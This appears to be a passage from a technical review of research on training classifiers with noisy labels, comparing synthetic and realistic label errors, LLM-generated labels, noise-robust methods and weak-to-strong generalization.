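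Yuan and colleagues also tested datasets in which people had verified that 1% to 4% of the labels were wrong. The methods barely differed, which is unsurprising because so few errors do little damage. In AlleNoise, 15% symmetric noise lowered scores by 2.9 points, and 15% real errors lowered them by 11.1. If the harm is proportional to the noise rate, 4% noise would lower scores by 0.8 to 3 points, and even a perfect remedy could gain no more than that. These tests can show that a method is safe to use on fairly clean data, but they reveal little about how well it handles errors.

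### Benchmarks where realistic noise does less harm

Two other benchmarks seem to contradict AlleNoise. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) searched the web for images by class name and had people check 212,588 of the results. They then replaced up to 80% of the images in two clean datasets with wrongly labelled search results for the same class. For comparison, they applied symmetric noise at the same rates.

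The table shows the best accuracy that plain training reached, averaged over ten noise rates from 0% to 80%.

| Data and training | Symmetric noise | Web errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of object, from scratch | 58.3% | 64.9% |
| 100 kinds of object, pre-trained | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| 196 car models, from scratch | 53.8% | 77.7% |
| 196 car models, pre-trained | 70.0% | 82.4% |

Web errors did less harm than symmetric noise in three of the four comparisons and about as much in the fourth. But they were harder to correct. At 50% noise on the 100 kinds of object, the team's own remedy raised peak accuracy by 16.3 points under symmetric noise and by only 2.4 points with web errors. Accuracy also fell much less after its peak with web errors, so early stopping helped less.

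Wu, Ding and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion for text in *NoisywikiHow*. Their dataset has 89,143 steps from how-to articles in 158 categories. The model must identify the purpose of each step. For example, the right answer for "Check calories on food packaging" is "Losing Weight".

To create errors, the team kept the label and replaced the text with a similar one from another category:

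1. Represent each step by the average of BART's vectors for its verbs. BART is a pre-trained language model.
2. For each training step, find the most similar step in a pool of texts from other categories.
3. Rank the training steps by this similarity, which the team treats as a measure of how easily a person would confuse them.
4. At a noise rate of 40%, replace the top 40% with their closest matches.

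One result is "Rinse off the paste using warm water" with the label "Coloring Hair", although it came from an article on lightening skin.

Over 20 epochs, test accuracy declined less with these errors than with symmetric noise at the same rate. Wu and colleagues conclude that models generalise better under realistic noise, which holds late in training but not for the best score a model reaches. The next table gives their reported test accuracies for fine-tuned BART, which appear to be peak scores.

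| Method | Similar texts, 40% | Similar texts, 60% | Symmetric, 40% | Symmetric, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.6 | 49.8 | 55.7 | 51.5 |
| Co-teaching | 54.6 | 49.2 | 56.9 | 53.0 |
| SEAL | 57.4 | 52.7 | 59.0 | 54.7 |

At both rates, plain fine-tuning did slightly worse with similar texts than with symmetric noise, so a developer who stops training at the right moment would see no advantage from the realistic errors.

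Co-teaching helped only under symmetric noise. At 40% noise, the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled examples were clearly separate at epoch 4 under symmetric noise, but overlapped heavily under noise based on similar texts. SEAL, which repeatedly retrains the model on its own averaged predictions, helped under both types of noise. It also gained 1.6 points when there was no noise, so some of its advantage may have little to do with wrong labels.

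#### How the findings fit together

Label errors that do more harm are not necessarily harder to correct. Symmetric noise can do a lot of harm late in training, when the model memorises it, but its errors are easy to detect early on. Plausible errors are harder to detect, and if they also do little harm, correcting them recovers less accuracy.

One likely reason real errors were so damaging in AlleNoise is that each misfiled product belongs to a category that the test covers, so a false rule about safety shoes lowers the score on safety shoes. The other two benchmarks replace the input instead of the label, and many of the new inputs belong to none of the classes in the test. A wrongly labelled picture of something other than a car may teach the model a false rule, but that rule does little damage if no such picture appears in the test set.

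The errors in AlleNoise are also concentrated in certain categories. Jiang and colleagues instead applied the same noise rate to every class, and Wu and colleagues applied the same rate to each of three broad groups of categories.

Rączkowska and colleagues argue that NoisywikiHow isn't directly comparable with their dataset because people cleaned its data, which removed the real errors, and its team then injected synthetic ones. The objection to synthetic errors is stronger, because they came from a similarity formula rather than from annotators. The claim about cleaning is less accurate, since people judged only which category names to keep and automatic filters handled the individual texts. Neither point applies to Jiang and colleagues' pictures, whose wrong labels came from real image searches.

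### Earlier tests on text

Researchers had long suspected that remedies for injected noise might not work on people's mistakes. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, asked how best to use 12,000 annotations from crowd workers. Labelling 12,000 texts once always beat labelling 4,000 texts three times each and taking a majority vote. They also proposed labelling 10,000 texts once, then using the remaining 2,000 annotations to relabel the 1,000 texts with the highest losses. This method beat plain training by 0.1 to 0.7 points on average across four tasks.

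Chen and colleagues also replaced the crowd's errors in a sentiment dataset with errors generated from an invented transition matrix. They report that eight methods then performed about equally well, and suggest that methods designed for this kind of noise may struggle with natural mistakes. But their scores show little contrast between the two kinds of error. The gap between the best and worst method was 0.9 points with both, and scores on this task had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between training runs.

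Stronger evidence came from news headlines in two African languages, Hausa and Yorùbá, labelled by rules that used word lists. One rule assigned a headline to the "Africa" class if it contained the name of an African country or capital. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu and colleagues found that the remedies they tried didn't help on this data. Agro and Aldarmaki (2023) then tested more methods in *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*.

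| Method | Hausa, 50% of labels wrong | Yorùbá, 33% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT, clean labels | 82.7% | 76.2% |
| Plain BERT, noisy labels | 47.0% | 64.7% |
| Co-teaching | 48.1% | 64.4% |
| Removing high-loss examples | 47.2% | 62.2% |
| CETA | 49.3% | 68.1% |

CETA trains two classifiers on top of a shared language model and learns mainly from examples on which they agree. It recovered 29% of the lost accuracy on Yorùbá but only 7% on Hausa, where half the labels were wrong. Agro and Aldarmaki found no significant gains on two English datasets with label errors based on disagreements between crowd workers. They point out that some of those disagreements may reflect ambiguous texts, which may have no single right label.

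NoiseBench fits the same pattern, since even the best of its noise-robust methods added little to plain fine-tuning.

### When a language model writes the labels

Developers increasingly use a large language model to label training data for a smaller one. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (May 2025) compares the resulting label errors with other kinds on SemEval, a set of sentences each labelled with one of nine relations, such as cause and effect.

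Llama-3-70B got about half the labels wrong. It was much more accurate on some relations than others, and it tended to confuse particular pairs. Other language models confused similar pairs. Under symmetric noise, by contrast, every relation had about the same error rate and the wrong labels were spread evenly.

The next table shows BERT's test accuracy after training on three sets of labels. Rules written by experts produced the third set, which has a much lower noise rate, so its scores are useful mainly for comparing methods with one another.

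| Method | Symmetric, 50% wrong | Llama-3-70B, about 50% wrong | Rules, about 16% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.1% | 51.6% | 84.1% |
| Co-teaching | 70.3% | 52.5% | 79.0% |
| JoCoR | 73.5% | 53.3% | 79.2% |
| SiDyP | 74.3% | 64.3% | 85.9% |

At roughly the same noise rate, plain fine-tuning scored 13.5 points lower with Llama's errors than with symmetric noise. Under symmetric noise, Co-teaching gained 5 points and JoCoR, a related method that also trains two networks on low-loss examples, gained 8. Both gained less than two points with Llama's errors and lost about five points with the rules' errors.

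SiDyP, the method that the experimenters developed for errors of this kind, did much better. It works in four steps:

1. Fine-tune BERT on the noisy labels and pick out suspect examples by their distance from their labels.
2. Look up the labels of each text's nearest neighbours among the other examples. If the neighbours largely agree, use their label. Otherwise keep several candidates, each with a weight.
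3. Train a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step, to predict the true label from the text and its noisy label.
4. During training, give more weight to candidates that match the diffusion model's predictions.

SiDyP beat plain fine-tuning by 12.7 points with Llama's labels, compared with 9.2 points under symmetric noise. So a remedy can help with systematic errors, at least if similar texts carry useful evidence about the right label. It should help less if the annotator mislabels a whole group of similar texts in the same way, because a text's neighbours will then have the same wrong label.

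The gains also varied by task. On a 20-topic newsgroup dataset, SiDyP scored 72.7%, compared with 71.2% for plain fine-tuning and 74.0% for Llama itself, so a developer who could run Llama would have done better to use its answers directly. In the CANOLA experiments on AGNews, SiDyP made the labels worse.

#### Different prompts, different errors

In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (August 2026) reported results for two newer annotators, the open models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, which had labelled names and other terms in four datasets. The scores below are F1.

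| Data | Language model itself | Small model, its labels | Small model, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes (18 types of name) | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| NoiseBench (news) | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Wikigold (Wikipedia) | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

The small models scored within about three points of their annotators, well below their scores with clean labels. They evidently could do the task better, but they learned to label the way their annotators did.

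The mix of errors depended on both the prompt and the model. On NoiseBench, gpt-oss-120b's most common mistake with a basic prompt was to label non-names as names (43% of errors). With a prompt refined automatically by another method, half of its errors were names given the wrong type. On the medical texts, missed terms were the most common error for every combination of model and prompt.

Existing robust losses, including generalised cross-entropy, scored within one point of plain fine-tuning on all four datasets. Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore designed losses that each target one kind of error. If the small model's prediction differs from a label of the targeted kind, the loss may exclude that word. The cut-off comes from a two-curve mixture fitted to the model's confidence.

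Their rule, as printed, drops the word when the model's confidence in its own prediction is *below* the cut-off, so a label stays in the training data when the model predicts a different one with high confidence. This is odd, because a confident conflicting prediction would normally be the stronger sign of an error.

The table shows F1 for DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, averaged over three sets of labels per dataset.

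| Data | Plain | Ignore suspected missed names | Ignore suspect name labels | Ignore spurious names only | One cut-off for all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 69.6 | 70.7 | 68.8 | 68.4 | 64.4 |
| NoiseBench | 73.7 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 74.7 | 73.6 |
| OntoNotes | 58.7 | 59.5 | 56.6 | 58.2 | 56.9 |
| Wikigold | 62.2 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 63.5 | 62.4 |

The best loss for each dataset gained between 0.8 and 2.0 points, but no single loss was best everywhere. In nine of the 12 sets of labels, the best loss was aimed at the most common error. Targeting every kind of error at once usually made results worse. Even with separate cut-offs for missed names and suspect name labels, the combined loss ignored more than twice as many words as the two separate losses put together, which left too little to learn from.

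A developer who can't tell which errors are most common should expect a smaller gain. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the loss for missed names as the default, with an average gain of about 0.65 points across the four datasets. To choose better, the developer needs a small set of trusted labels to find out what kinds of mistake the annotator makes.

There is plenty of room for improvement in principle, but the errors are hard to find. When the team used the correct labels to remove exactly the mislabeled words from the loss, the small model scored almost as well as it did with clean training data.

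### Copying a supervisor's mistakes

A model trained on labels with random errors can be more accurate than those labels. With half of SemEval's labels flipped at random, BERT scored 65.1%, about 15 points better than the labels it learned from. Llama-3-70B scored 47.5% on the SemEval test, and BERT trained on Llama's labels scored 51.6%, only about four points better than Llama.

The difference comes from which examples are mislabeled. If 15% of sports articles, chosen at random, are labeled "business", correct labels still outnumber wrong ones among both match reports and articles on club finances.

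If the same 15% are all the articles on club finances, nothing in the labels shows that they belong under sports, and more labels from the same supervisor will only reinforce the mistake.

The model may still know better from its pre-training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where a small model labels the data for a much larger one. They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

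(student's score − supervisor's score) / (student's score with correct labels − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor scores 60%, and the student scores 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap between 60% and 90%.

The larger models usually did better than their supervisors, but plain fine-tuning typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap on predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Results were better on language-understanding tasks, especially with an extra loss term that reinforces the larger model's own confident predictions. With that term, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap when its supervisor was at about the level of GPT-2.

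The extra term helps when the student's answer is correct and its supervisor's label is wrong. If the student learned the same error as its supervisor in pre-training, the term reinforces that error.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) connect the gain to disagreement mathematically in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For predictions of a number, measured by squared error, they prove that

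student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (average squared difference between student and supervisor).

The proof assumes that the student can represent the true answer and that the set of functions it can learn has a convenient mathematical shape. If the student copies its supervisor exactly, the difference between them is zero and the formula does not guarantee any improvement.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that student models gained more from supervisors whose mistakes were less like their own. If two annotators are equally accurate, a developer would probably do better with the one that gets different questions wrong from the student.
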